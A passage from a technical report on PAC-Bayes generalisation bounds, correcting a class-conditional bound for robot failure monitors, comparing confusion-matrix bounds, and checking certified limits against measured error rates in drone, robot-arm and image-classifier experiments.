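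The left side of the printed theorem is also wrong for its purpose. It contains the expected value of the loss after division by $C$, whereas the proof bounds the loss before division. With $\theta=1$, the factor $1/\underline p_F$ cancels, so the printed left side is only the joint rate of missed failures. Farid and colleagues use the theorem to calculate limits on the conditional rates, so they evidently intend the version in the proof.

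The assumption that $\hat W(Q)\le1/2$ does not hold for every posterior. Farid and colleagues justify it by noting that a predictor that always gives the same answer has a weighted error of $\theta$ or $1-\theta$, the smaller of which is at most 1/2. This shows that some predictor satisfies the assumption, but the theorem is meant to cover all posteriors. With $\theta=1$, the never-warning monitor from their toy problem has a weighted error of 1. Replacing $\rho/2$ with $\rho\,\hat W(Q)$ removes the need for the assumption and gives a smaller term for any posterior with a weighted error below 1/2. In the example, it adds 0.05 instead of 0.13.

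Finally, the proof supports a confidence of $1-2\delta$ rather than $1-\delta$, because the lower limits can fail with total probability $\delta$ and the PAC-Bayes bound can also fail with probability $\delta$. The engineer can correct this by halving $\delta$ in both places.

### A repair that keeps the conclusion

The approach is sound despite these problems. The engineer can remove the dependence on the sample by bounding the two joint rates, $J_F$ and $J_S$, before using the estimated class frequencies. The loss for $J_F$ is 1 for an episode that is a missed failure and 0 otherwise, and the loss for $J_S$ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Both losses are fixed in advance, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem applies to each.

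She then combines four statements, allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/4$: a PAC-Bayes limit on $J_F(Q)$ for all posteriors, another on $J_S(Q)$, and a lower limit on each of $p_F$ and $p_S$. By the union bound, all four hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they do, every posterior and every weight $\theta$ satisfy

$$W(Q)\;\le\;\frac{\theta}{\underline p_F}\,\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\hat J_F(Q)\,|\,K'\big)+\frac{1-\theta}{\underline p_S}\,\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\hat J_S(Q)\,|\,K'\big),\qquad K'=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(8\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

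The lower limits can come from the same sample because they are no longer part of a loss.

If she uses the additive form instead of the kl inverse, the complexity terms add up to $C$ times the usual one, as in the original theorem. The repaired bound therefore has the structure Farid and colleagues intended, and the smaller shares of $\delta$ loosen it only slightly.

The kl inverse makes a much bigger difference. For the missed-failure rate alone, the engineer needs only two of the four statements, each of which may be false with probability 0.005. In the example, the observed joint rate is 2%, its kl limit is 2.9%, and the exact binomial form gives a lower limit of 9.2% on the frequency of failures. Dividing 2.9% by 9.2% limits the missed-failure rate to 31%, down from 68%.

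### Bounding each class separately

She can also avoid the class frequencies altogether. The missed-failure rate is an ordinary error rate among failing episodes, so she can apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the failing episodes alone. The cost is 1 if the monitor gives no timely warning and 0 otherwise, and the sample size is the number of failing episodes, $n_F$:

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\frac{\hat J_F(Q)}{\hat p_F}\,\Big\|\,\frac{J_F(Q)}{p_F}\right)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n_F}/\delta)}{n_F}.$$

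The bound remains valid even though the number of failing episodes is random. Given that number, the failing episodes are independent draws from the source's distribution of failing episodes. The bound therefore fails with probability at most $\delta$ for any number of failing episodes that meets the minimum of eight in Maurer's theorem. The engineer can train the posterior on all episodes, because the theorem covers every posterior. For the false-alarm rate, she applies the same bound to the successful episodes and divides $\delta$ between the two bounds.

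This approach helps most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 episodes fail, the divergence is 5 and $\delta=0.01$. Even if the engineer knows the failure frequency $p_F$ exactly, dividing the additive joint bound by it turns the complexity term of 0.027 into 2.7, which makes the bound vacuous. The within-class bound uses only the 100 failing episodes, but its additive complexity term is 0.25. Apart from the log terms, dividing the joint bound gives a term proportional to $1/(p_F\sqrt N)$, while the within-class term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_FN}$. The first is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{p_F}$, which is 10 when 1% of episodes fail.

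This contradicts a remark by Farid and colleagues that, with their theorem, a fixed number of episodes from the rarer class is enough for a bound at a given confidence level. The remark is true of the within-class bound, which needs about 100 failures for a complexity term of 0.25, however rare failures are. Even if the class frequency is known, Farid and colleagues' theorem needs about 1,200 failures to bring its last term down to 0.25 when 10% of episodes fail, and about 14,000 when 1% do. They also warn that dividing a joint rate by a small class frequency gives a loose result, but their factor $C$ is such a division when $\theta=1$.

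Most of the difference arises because the additive form is loose at low error rates, and the kl inverse removes that looseness. Suppose the monitor misses 20 of the 100 failures, so the joint rate is 0.2%. The kl limit on the joint rate is 0.55%, and dividing by the known failure frequency of 1% gives 55%. The kl form of the within-class bound gives 44%. If the monitor misses no failures, the two limits are 15% and 12%.

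The within-class bound remains tighter partly because its log term contains $\sqrt{n_F}$ instead of $\sqrt N$. The gap is larger in practice, because the engineer does not know the class frequency and has to divide by a lower limit on it.

### Limits on a whole table of errors

A classifier with many classes can make many kinds of error, and some can be more serious than others. Its confusion matrix shows how often it gives each label to each true class. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, gives the earliest PAC-Bayes bound on such a matrix. Each row of the paper's matrix contains the conditional error rates for one true class, and the diagonal, which would hold the correct answers, is set to zero.

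They measure the gap between the observed matrix $\hat A$ and the true matrix $A$ by its operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With $q$ classes and $n_-$ cases in the smallest class, their bound is

$$\|\hat A-A\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{8q}{n_--8q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{n_-}{4\delta}\Big]}.$$

The proof writes the observed matrix as a sum of one matrix per case. A correctly classified case contributes only zeros, and an error contributes a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 divided by the number of cases in its class. The proof then uses Tropp's matrix version of Hoeffding's inequality instead of the usual one. The entries depend on the class counts in the sample, much like the losses that caused the problem above, but here the argument works if the counts are treated as given, as in the within-class bound. The conference paper requires more than eight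 cases per class, but the formula makes sense only with more than $8q$, the condition Morvant and colleagues give in the technical report.

The bound is very loose. For a monitor with two classes, the norm is the larger of the gaps in the two conditional rates. With 1,000 failures, a divergence of 5 and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the norm allows a gap of 0.50, while the additive within-class bound adds only 0.08 to the missed-failure rate. With 100 failures, the bound on the norm is vacuous.

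Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2024), in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, extend Maurer's theorem from two outcomes to any finite number. The engineer divides all outcomes into $k$ types. For the monitor, these could be correct decisions, missed failures and false alarms. Let $\hat u_j$ be the observed share of type $j$ and $u_j$ its true probability, both averaged over $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

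$$\sum_{j=1}^k\hat u_j\ln\frac{\hat u_j}{u_j}\;\le\;B,\qquad B=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(\xi(N,k)/\delta)}{N},$$

where

$$\xi(N,k)=\sqrt\pi\,e^{1/(12N)}\Big(\frac N2\Big)^{\frac{k-1}{2}}\sum_{z=0}^{k-1}\binom kz\Big(\frac2N\Big)^{z/2}\frac{1}{\Gamma\big(\frac{k-z}{2}\big)}$$

and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The proof follows Maurer's with the multinomial distribution in place of the binomial.

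With two types, $\xi$ is about $1.25\sqrt N$, slightly below Maurer's $2\sqrt N$. Each additional type multiplies $\xi$ by roughly $\sqrt N$. For $N=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the log term is 9.5 with two types, 13.9 with three and 18.0 with four.

Adams and colleagues describe their result as the first PAC-Bayes bound to give such detailed information. However, Benabbou and Lang (2017), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Multi-class Learning*, had already bounded the same divergence for errors grouped by cost, including the option of leaving a case unclassified. In place of $\xi$, their bound has the number of ways to distribute $N$ cases among $k$ types. For three types and 10,000 cases, this number is about 50 million, while $\xi$ is about 10,000, so the newer bound is considerably tighter.

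### Changing the costs after training

A bound on the whole table lets the engineer later change how heavily she weights each type of error. For example, she may decide that missed failures matter more when the drone flies over a crowd than over an empty field. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound covers one set of error weights chosen in advance, or several if she divides $\delta$ among them. The bound of Adams and colleagues covers all sets of error weights at once because it limits the probabilities in the table.

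For any costs $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k$, the limit on the expected cost is the highest value of $\sum_j\ell_ju_j$ among all tables that satisfy the bound. If every type occurs in the sample, the worst such table has the form

$$u_j=\hat u_j\,\frac{s}{t-\ell_j},$$

where $t$ is greater than every cost and $s$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Expensive errors have a smaller denominator, so their probabilities increase the most. A computer only has to search for the single number $t$ at which the divergence reaches $B$. Adams and colleagues also derive the gradient of the resulting limit, which makes it usable as a training objective.

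Suppose the monitor's training sample has 2% missed failures and 4.5% false alarms, again with $N=10{,}000$, a divergence of 5 and $\delta=0.01$. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed failure a loss of 3, the average training loss is 0.105. The worst table that satisfies the bound has 2.9% missed failures and 5.0% false alarms, for an expected loss of 0.137. Bounding the two joint rates separately, with $\delta/2$ each, gives limits of 2.9% and 5.8% and a total of 0.144. This total is larger because it takes both rates at their worst at the same time. If the engineer had fixed the two losses before drawing the sample, an ordinary bound would have given 0.138, so being able to choose them afterwards does not loosen the bound in this example.

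Adams and colleagues tested their method on two image collections, with losses of 1 and 3 for the two kinds of error. On MNIST, where the task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the average training loss was 0.153 and the certified limit was 0.264. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, the figures were 0.613 and 0.838. Both limits hold with 94% confidence. The skin classifier missed cancerous or precancerous lesions in 20% of all images. Minimising the bound did not improve the classifier, because the posterior hardly moved from the prior. Adams and colleagues suspect that this was due to the smaller sample, which had 5,860 images compared with 10,000 for MNIST. With fewer images, each unit of divergence between the posterior and the prior raises the bound more.

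They also compared the set of error tables allowed by their bound with the set allowed by separate kl bounds on the individual error types. Their set was about a tenth smaller on MNIST but slightly larger on the skin images. In nine artificial settings, it was smaller in four, larger in three and about equal in two. Their bound did best with many error types and few cases. With 25 types and 300 cases, for example, its set was less than a third of the size of the other. The bound of Morvant and colleagues either did not apply or excluded practically nothing.

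The error-table bound can also limit conditional rates without a separate estimate of the class frequencies, although Adams and colleagues do not derive this. The engineer uses four types, one for each combination of warning or silence with failure or success. The divergence between the observed and true tables then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_F\|p_F)+\hat p_F\,\mathrm{kl}\left(\frac{\hat J_F}{\hat p_F}\Big\|\frac{J_F}{p_F}\right)+\hat p_S\,\mathrm{kl}\left(\frac{\hat J_S}{\hat p_S}\Big\|\frac{J_S}{p_S}\right)\;\le\;B.$$

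No part is negative, so the second is at most $B$ on its own. Dividing by $\hat p_F=n_F/N$ gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\frac{\hat J_F}{\hat p_F}\Big\|\frac{J_F}{p_F}\right)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(\xi(N,4)/\delta)}{n_F}.$$

This is the within-class bound with a larger log term. In exchange, the same $\delta$ also covers the false-alarm rate, the class frequencies and every combination of them.

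### How many failures a certificate needs

The methods give very different limits for the same data. In both columns of the following table, the sample has 10,000 episodes, the monitor misses 20% of the failing episodes, the KL divergence is 5 and $\delta=0.01$. Where a method divides by an estimated frequency, the lower limit comes from the exact binomial form and uses half of $\delta$, except in the first row, which follows the original formula.

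| Limit on the missed-failure rate | 1,000 failures | 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Farid and colleagues | 68% | vacuous |
| Additive joint bound, divided by frequency | 52% | vacuous |
| kl joint bound, divided by frequency | 31% | 74% |
| Error table with four types | 29% | 53% |
| Within-class bound, additive form | 28% | 45% |
| Within-class bound, kl form | 27% | 44% |

The within-class bound in its kl form is the simplest and best choice for an engineer who wants limits on the two conditional rates. Bounding the false-alarm rate as well loosens the limits only slightly, since halving $\delta$ adds only 0.7 to the log term. The error table becomes more useful as the number of error types grows.

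Even the best method needs enough failures to learn from. With a divergence of 5 and $\delta=0.01$, the engineer needs 121 failing episodes to certify a missed-failure rate below 10%, even if the monitor misses none of them. If the system fails in 10% of episodes, she has to run about 1,200. If it fails in one episode out of a thousand, she has to run about 121,000, almost all of which provide information only about false alarms. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The most reliable policy in their experiments succeeded about 87.5% of the time, and they expect that one that succeeds 99.9% of the time may require a very large training sample unless the engineer can make further assumptions.

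## Robot experiments: bounds against measured error rates

A simulator can generate unlimited new environments, so an engineer can compute a bound, measure the error rate on thousands of new cases from the same distribution, and compare the two. Farid and colleagues did this for failure monitors, Majumdar and colleagues for control policies, and Gurgen and colleagues for motion planners. In every simulated test that met the theorem's assumptions, the bound was higher than the measured error rate. The difference ranged from less than one percentage point to fifteen.

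### The tasks

Farid and colleagues used a Parrot Swing, a small drone that can take off vertically and hover. Its policy is a neural network that receives a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, and picks a manoeuvre from a fixed set. In the "standard" setting, obstacles stand at random positions, the drone flies nearly straight, and it crashes in 25.3% of simulated flights. The "occluded" setting adds obstacles that are deliberately hidden from the starting point behind the first ones. The policy has to choose a curved path from the single image taken at that point, and the drone crashes in 51.4% of these flights.

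Their second robot is an arm that moves towards a mug in five steps and then closes its gripper. A trial fails if the arm does not lift the mug or if the gripper presses on it with more than 20 newtons before grasping. The team saved the arm's policy at three points during training to get versions with different failure rates. In simulation, "High" fails in 12.4% of trials, "Medium" in 22.3% and "Low" in 48.5%. The gripper cannot reach the mug in the first two steps, so the team trained the monitors only on the last three. They then tested the monitors in 5,000 new environments.

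Majumdar and colleagues learned policies rather than monitors, so their bounds limit how often the robot fails. In one experiment, a simulated ground vehicle drives at 2.5 metres per second for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders. It measures distances along 20 rays and steers by a weighted sum of their inverses, which turns it away from nearby obstacles. In the first version, the posterior is a distribution over 50 fixed sets of weights, with a uniform prior. In the second, ten weights vary freely and have normal distributions. The team estimated the true collision rates from 100,000 new environments. They also trained a neural network to choose grasps for a simulated arm, using 2,000 objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, and tested it on 1,000 others.

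Gurgen and colleagues simulated a car weaving through slower traffic on a five-lane highway and a drone flying among 50 cylinders in wind. The loss is the share of manoeuvres that the robot fails to complete before a collision. A car that crashes after completing seven of its ten manoeuvres has a loss of 0.3.

The paper concludes from a 16.23% limit on the average cost that the car will get through at least 83.77% of new environments. This does not follow, because a late collision adds as little as 0.1 to the total, so collisions can be much more common than the average cost suggests. If the car completed half of its manoeuvres before a typical collision, an average cost of 16% would mean a collision in 32% of environments.

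### Limits and measured rates in simulation

In this table, $N$ is the number of environments used to compute the bound, and the gap is in percentage points. "Funnels" are sets of states that a robot provably stays inside during a manoeuvre, even when disturbed.

| Source | Experiment | $N$ | Limit | Measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | Drone monitor, standard | 10,000 | 12.8% | 10.1% | 2.7 |
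| | Drone monitor, occluded | 10,000 | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2.9 |
| | Arm monitor, High | 5,000 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2.9 |
| | Arm monitor, Medium | 5,000 | 13.0% | 10.1% | 2.9 |
| | Arm monitor, Low | 5,000 | 14.2% | 11.8% | 2.4 |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Vehicle, 50 policies | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% | 9.1 |
| | Vehicle, 50 policies | 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% | 5.1 |
| | Vehicle, 50 policies | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% | 3.3 |
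| | Vehicle, 50 policies | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| | Vehicle, ten free weights | 100 | 22.4% | 7.5% | 14.9 |
| | Arm, neural network | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% | 11.4 |
| Gurgen and colleagues | Car with funnels, disturbed | 4,000 | 16.2% | 14.4% | 1.8 |
| | Car without funnels, disturbed | 4,000 | 16.7% | 17.4% | −0.7 |
| | Drone with funnels, in wind | 4,000 | 19.7% | 19.0% | 0.7 |

Only the car planner trained without funnels exceeded its bound. This does not contradict the theorem, which covered that planner only in undisturbed runs, where its cost was 15.8%.

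These comparisons cannot test the confidence level, because each row of the table comes from a single training sample. Majumdar et al. and Gurgen et al. used 99% confidence, so their bounds should fail for at most one training sample in a hundred. Checking that would take hundreds of repetitions of the whole procedure, including the training. The table is much more informative about how loose the bounds are.

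### Why the monitors' limits are about three points too high

From here on, the explanations of the gaps are this report's own reconstructions from the published numbers. Farid and colleagues do not report the training losses of their monitors, the KL divergences, or the $\delta$ used in their experiments. The calculations assume $\delta = 0.01$, as in the other two papers.

They computed the limits on the overall error rate with the additive form. Its complexity term is smallest when the posterior equals the prior, which makes the KL divergence zero:

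$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}=\begin{cases}0.022 & \text{for } N=10{,}000,\\ 0.031 & \text{for } N=5{,}000.\end{cases}$$

The bound adds this amount even for a monitor that learned nothing from the second part of the data. For the drone, it makes up about four fifths of the gap in both settings. The value of $\delta$ is unknown but hardly affects this, since even $\delta=0.1$ gives 0.019 and 0.027.

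For the arm, the smallest possible complexity term is larger than the gap between the bound and the measured error rate. This can happen because the theorem adds the complexity term to the training error, not to the measured rate. In the "Low" setting, the training error can have been at most 14.2% − 3.1% = 11.1%, slightly below the measured 11.8%. That difference is about one standard error for two samples of 5,000 episodes.

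The KL divergence between posterior and prior must therefore have been small. If the training cost of the standard drone monitor equalled its measured error rate, the divergence was about 5. Even if the training costs were one percentage point below the measured rates, the divergences were at most about 20 for the drone monitors and 6 for the arm monitors. For comparison, moving 40 weights by one prior standard deviation each adds 20 to the divergence. The posteriors therefore stayed close to their pre-trained priors, the pattern that García-Pérez and colleagues criticised in image classification.

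The training objective may have contributed to this. Farid and colleagues minimised the additive form, which at these error rates increases more with each unit of divergence than the kl inverse does. The prior may also have already been about as good as this kind of network gets.

The additive form also made the certificates looser than necessary. If the training cost equaled the measured rate, the kl inverse would lower the limit from 12.8% to about 11.8% for the standard drone monitor and from 8.7% to about 7.3% for the "High" arm monitor. Majumdar and colleagues report kl inverse limits for the vehicle policies, whose gap is 1.3 points instead of 2.7 with the same 10,000 environments and a similar error rate.

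### Small samples and too few draws

For the 50 vehicle policies, the divergence cannot explain much of the gap between the limit and the measured collision rate. With a uniform prior, it is at most $\ln 50=3.9$, while the log term is already 7.6 for 100 environments. The limits are loose mainly because the samples are small. As the number of environments $N$ grows from 100 to 10,000, the limit falls from 17.8% to 9.6%, but the measured collision rate falls only from 8.7% to 8.3%.

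The bound also moved closer to the measured error rate as the number of environments grew in two other obstacle worlds, where all the cylinders in an environment have the same radius. In the world where thin cylinders were more likely, the bound fell from 10.7% with 500 environments to 6.6% with 10,000, while the measured rate stayed between 5.4% and 5.7%. In the world with thicker cylinders on average, the bound fell from 17.0% to 9.6%, while the measured rate stayed around 8%.

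The limit of 17.8% from only 100 environments is lower than one would expect. If the training cost had equalled the true 8.7%, the kl inverse would have given at least 23.6%, even with no divergence. The training cost must therefore have been 4.9% or less. The 100 environments happened to be easy for the chosen policies, and the bound absorbed the error, as it should. (The additive form would have been useless here, because its complexity term alone is at least 19.5 points.)

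The vehicle with ten free weights has the largest gap in the table, nearly 15 points. Having only 100 environments is enough to explain this gap, even without the richer set of policies. With the same number of environments, a posterior identical to its prior, with a training cost of 7.5%, would also get a limit of about 22%.

For the arm's neural network, by contrast, the limit is 11.4 points above the test result, and almost half of that gap comes from estimating the training cost with only 1,000 networks. With a training cost of 18.0%, the theorem alone would give a limit of 21.9% at zero divergence, and correcting for the 1,000 draws raises this to 27.3%. The remaining two points correspond to a divergence of about 11, if the training cost was close to the test result. The prior was chosen without training data and favoured grasps near the object's centre, so training had to move the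 posterior further from it.

Majumdar and colleagues also trained the same network without a complexity term. The robot grasped 78.0% of the test objects with this network and 82.0% with the network trained on the bound. The comparison used 1,000 test objects and one training run of each kind, so it is modest evidence that the complexity term also reduces overfitting.

### Planners tested in wind

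Training the car's planner on funnels, rather than only on undisturbed paths, lowered its cost from 17.4% to 14.4% under random disturbances and from 15.8% to 13.8% without them. These figures come from the tables of Gurgen and colleagues, whose prose swaps the results with and without disturbances. The disturbances were drawn uniformly at random from the permitted ranges, rather than chosen as the worst ones.

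The drone's bound is tighter, but somewhat suspicious. It is 19.7%, and the measured cost was 15.7% in still air and 19.0% in wind. The 0.7-point gap in wind is narrower than the theorem would normally produce. The prior gives equal weight to 40 planners, so the divergence is between 0 and $\ln 40=3.7$. Solving the quadratic form for the training cost at these two values shows that the funnels' average cost on the 4,000 training environments was between 16.1% and 16.6%.

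The method assumes that a flight's cost never exceeds that of its chain of funnels. If that held here, the funnels' expected cost in new environments would be at least the 19.0% measured in wind, and the cost measured on the training sample would be at least 2.4 points too low, which is nearly four standard errors. More plausibly, wind sometimes changed the planner's choice of manoeuvre, so some flights had a higher cost than their funnels.

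However, the car planner without funnels shows a similar discrepancy in undisturbed runs. Its limit implies a training cost of at most 13.9%, but its measured cost was 15.8%, more than three standard errors higher. Disturbances could not have changed the manoeuvres in these runs, so some unreported difference between the training and test simulations may also explain part of the drone's excess. The measured costs are still below the limits in both cases, but by a smaller margin than they should be.

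### Separate limits on missed failures and false alarms

Farid and colleagues also retrained the monitors with different weights on missed failures, to show that an engineer can trade missed failures against false alarms. They plotted the two conditional rates for each version, together with the limits from their class-conditional theorem. For the drone, they measured the rates in 20,000 new environments. They describe the limits as strong and closely matched by the measured rates, but they show only curves and give no table of values.

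The theorem's formula gives a rather different impression. The next table shows how many percentage points the formula adds to each training rate with $\delta=0.01$ and zero divergence, the most favourable case. The table also includes the additive form of the within-class bound for comparison.

| Setting | Missed failures: theorem | Missed failures: within class | False alarms: theorem | False alarms: within class |
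|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 17.3 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Drone, occluded | 8.9 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Arm, Medium | 28.6 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 3.5 |

In the standard drone setting, if a monitor missed 15% of the crashes in training, the theorem would give an upper limit of 32% on its miss rate, and the within-class bound would give 19%. The choice of $\delta$ matters more here, but $\delta=0.1$ still leaves a margin of 14 points for missed crashes.

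A margin of 17 or 29 points is hard to call close. If the plotted limits are only a few points above the measured curves, the printed formula cannot have produced them at any usual confidence level. If they follow the formula, they match the measured rates much less closely than the limit on the overall error rate does. Either way, recomputing the limits with the within-class bound would need no new data.

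### Trials on physical robots

Farid and colleagues then tried the monitors on real hardware, with 15 flights in each drone setting and 30 grasps for each version of the arm's policy. Majumdar and colleagues had earlier flown the same type of drone with a policy trained on 1,000 simulated environments. Its guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. The last column gives exact binomial 95% intervals for the monitors' error rates and for the failure rate of Majumdar and colleagues' policy.

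| Trials | Limit | Errors | Missed failures | False alarms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone monitor, standard | 12.8% | 1 of 15 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 13 | 0.2–31.9% |
| Drone monitor, occluded | 15.4% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 1.7–40.5% |
| Arm monitor, High | 8.7% | 2 of 30 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 26 | 0.8–22.1% |
| Arm monitor, Medium | 13.0% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 23 | 3.8–30.7% |
| Arm monitor, Low | 14.2% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 18 | 3.8–30.7% |
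| Drone policy | 11.4% | 2 of 20 | | | 1.2–31.7% |

The error rate of the "Medium" arm monitor, 13.3%, is slightly above its limit of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that this is due to the small number of trials and differences between real and simulated camera images. The small number of trials is enough to explain it. If the monitor's true error rate on the real arm were the 10.1% measured in simulation, it would still make four or more errors in 30 trials about 36% of the time.

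The trials with error rates below their limits are equally weak evidence. If the standard drone monitor's real error rate were 25.6%, twice its limit, it would still make at most one error in 15 flights about 7% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the real rate is below 12.8%, the team would have needed about 90 flights with the same share of errors.

The drone never crashed because of a missed failure, but it would have crashed without the monitor in only 11 flights, nine of them in the occluded setting. The 95% interval for its missed-failure rate therefore still extends to 28%. For the arm, the monitors missed 2 of 23 failures across the three settings, which gives a 95% interval from 1% to 28%.

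The monitors were still useful in these trials, at least where failures were common. A monitor that never warns would have made nine errors instead of two in the occluded drone setting, and 12 instead of four with the "Low" arm policy. In the standard drone setting, it would have made two errors instead of one, a difference too small to show whether the monitor helped.

For the arm, even the wide intervals understate the uncertainty. The team divided 18 real mugs into six sets of three and ran five trials with each set in every setting, so the 30 trials per setting are not independent draws from a source of mugs. A single unusual mug can cause the monitor to err in several trials.

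### Why the simulated guarantee stops at the simulator

The theorem gives no formal guarantee for the hardware trials, however many are run. It covers only obstacle courses drawn from the same distribution as the training sample, which here was generated by a simulator. The simulator also determines how each run is scored, because it calculates how the robot moves and what its camera records. The hardware trials use courses from a different source, and a run on the same course can end differently on the real robot than in simulation.

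Both teams worked to make their simulations resemble the real experiments. Farid and colleagues flew each manoeuvre on the real drone, recorded the paths with a motion-capture system, and used the recordings in the simulator. For the arm, they added noise to the simulated depth images and changed the colour of 5% of the pixels. Majumdar and colleagues fitted their drone's equations of motion to measured flights.

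The drone trials also did not use a real depth camera, so they left out one of the hardest parts of the transfer. In both papers, the motion-capture system located the obstacles and the drone, and a computer calculated from these positions what a depth sensor would have measured. The drone trials therefore mainly test whether the simulated flight paths are realistic. The arm's trials are a better test of vision because the arm had a real camera on its wrist.

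An engineer could close the gap with one more measurement. Suppose the real obstacle layouts do come from the simulator's generator, so that she can run each layout in both worlds with the same monitor. The monitor's real error rate is then at most its simulated error rate plus the probability that it is right in the simulator and wrong on the robot. If she flies 60 such layouts and never sees this happen, the exact binomial limit on that probability is 4.9% at 95% confidence. The limit for the standard drone monitor would rise from 12.8% to 17.7%, and it would then apply to the real drone. (Its total failure probability would be $\delta$ plus 5%.)

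If failures are harmless, as in grasping, the engineer can also measure the training costs on the robot instead of in a simulator. The bound then covers the real robot directly, but $N$ is limited by how many grasps the arm can perform.

### Later robot work

A few trials can do more to refute a bound than to confirm it. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) treats a broken performance bound as evidence that the robot's environments no longer come from the training distribution, and reports detecting such changes within a handful of trials. The earlier drone policy shows why so few trials can be enough. If its failure rate were at most 11.4%, the probability of three or more failures in the first four flights would be at most about 0.5%.

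More recent papers use PAC-Bayes bounds mainly to train better robots, rather than to compare the bounds with measured error rates. *PAC-DP* (2026), for example, applies the theory to diffusion policies, which generate a robot's movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It derives a bound on the loss used to train these policies and turns the bound into a training objective. On simulated manipulation tasks and a real Franka arm, the resulting policies succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies, especially with little training data. But a bound on the training loss does not bound how often the arm fails, because a small error in imitating a movement can ruin one grasp and make no difference to another.

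*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) draws controllers from an optimised posterior and builds stability into the networks, so stability does not depend on the statistical bound. It reports better performance on new cases in synthetic and robotic tasks. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) lists two uses of PAC-Bayes bounds in robotics, as certificates and as training objectives. It stresses that a meaningful guarantee depends on the statistical properties of the process that generates the data. For robots trained in simulation, that process includes the simulator's physics, images and obstacle courses.

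## Benchmark studies on image classifiers and language models

A bound can track measured error rates by lying close to each one, which an engineer needs to certify a classifier's error rate, or by ranking classifiers in the right order, which an engineer needs to choose between designs. A bound can do either without the other. A bound that always equals the true error rate plus 50 percentage points ranks classifiers perfectly but is nearly useless as a limit on error. A bound that is never more than two points too high can still misrank two networks whose error rates differ by half a point.

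### The first useful limits for large networks

Large networks can reach almost zero training error even on images with random labels, where their true error rate is no better than guessing. A bound that depends only on network size and training error must hold in that case too, so it cannot guarantee better than guessing when a network of the same size reaches the same training error on correctly labeled images. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) report in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that, on MNIST, classical bounds of this kind are already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first layer.

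Dziugaite and Roy computed what they believed were the first error bounds below 100% for trained networks with more weights than training cases. They hypothesised that ordinary training finds good weights only where a large region of nearby weights is almost as good. They therefore started from the trained weights and adjusted a normal distribution around them to minimise the additive form of the bound. Langford and Caruana had tried something similar in 2001 on networks with two hidden units, varying one weight at a time to see how far it could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point. This method does not work for large networks, where a single weight often has almost no effect.

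Dziugaite and Roy divided $\delta$ among an infinite list of prior widths, with $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$ for the $j$-th, so that they could choose the width after training. Even choosing the hundredth width adds only 9.7 to the log term.

On a two-class version of MNIST, PAC-Bayes bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, depending on the architecture, while bounds from held-out data were about 3%. The gap comes almost entirely from the KL divergence, and the log term is negligible. If the training error was 3% on roughly 55,000 images, a bound of 16% corresponds to a divergence of about 5,000, and a bound of 22% to more than 8,000.

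### Learned priors on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got much closer by training the prior on part of the data. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) collects their results, including those in the table below. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. All limits hold with 96.5% confidence.

| Data and network | Data used for the prior | Images left for the bound | Limit | Test error |
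|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 30,000 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 30,000 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 30,000 | 29.0% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 18,000 | 23.8% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 50% | 30,000 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 70% | 18,000 | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 30,000 | 19.5% | 16.9% |
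| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 18,000 | 16.7% | 14.9% |

(The image counts for CIFAR-10 may be slightly too high. They add up to the whole collection of 60,000, of which researchers normally reserve 10,000 for testing.)

The bounds exceed the test errors by between half a percentage point and four points, but the gap is larger for small samples. On Spambase, a collection of emails, only 1,840 emails were left for computing the bound, which was 14.0%, compared with a test error of 7.7%.

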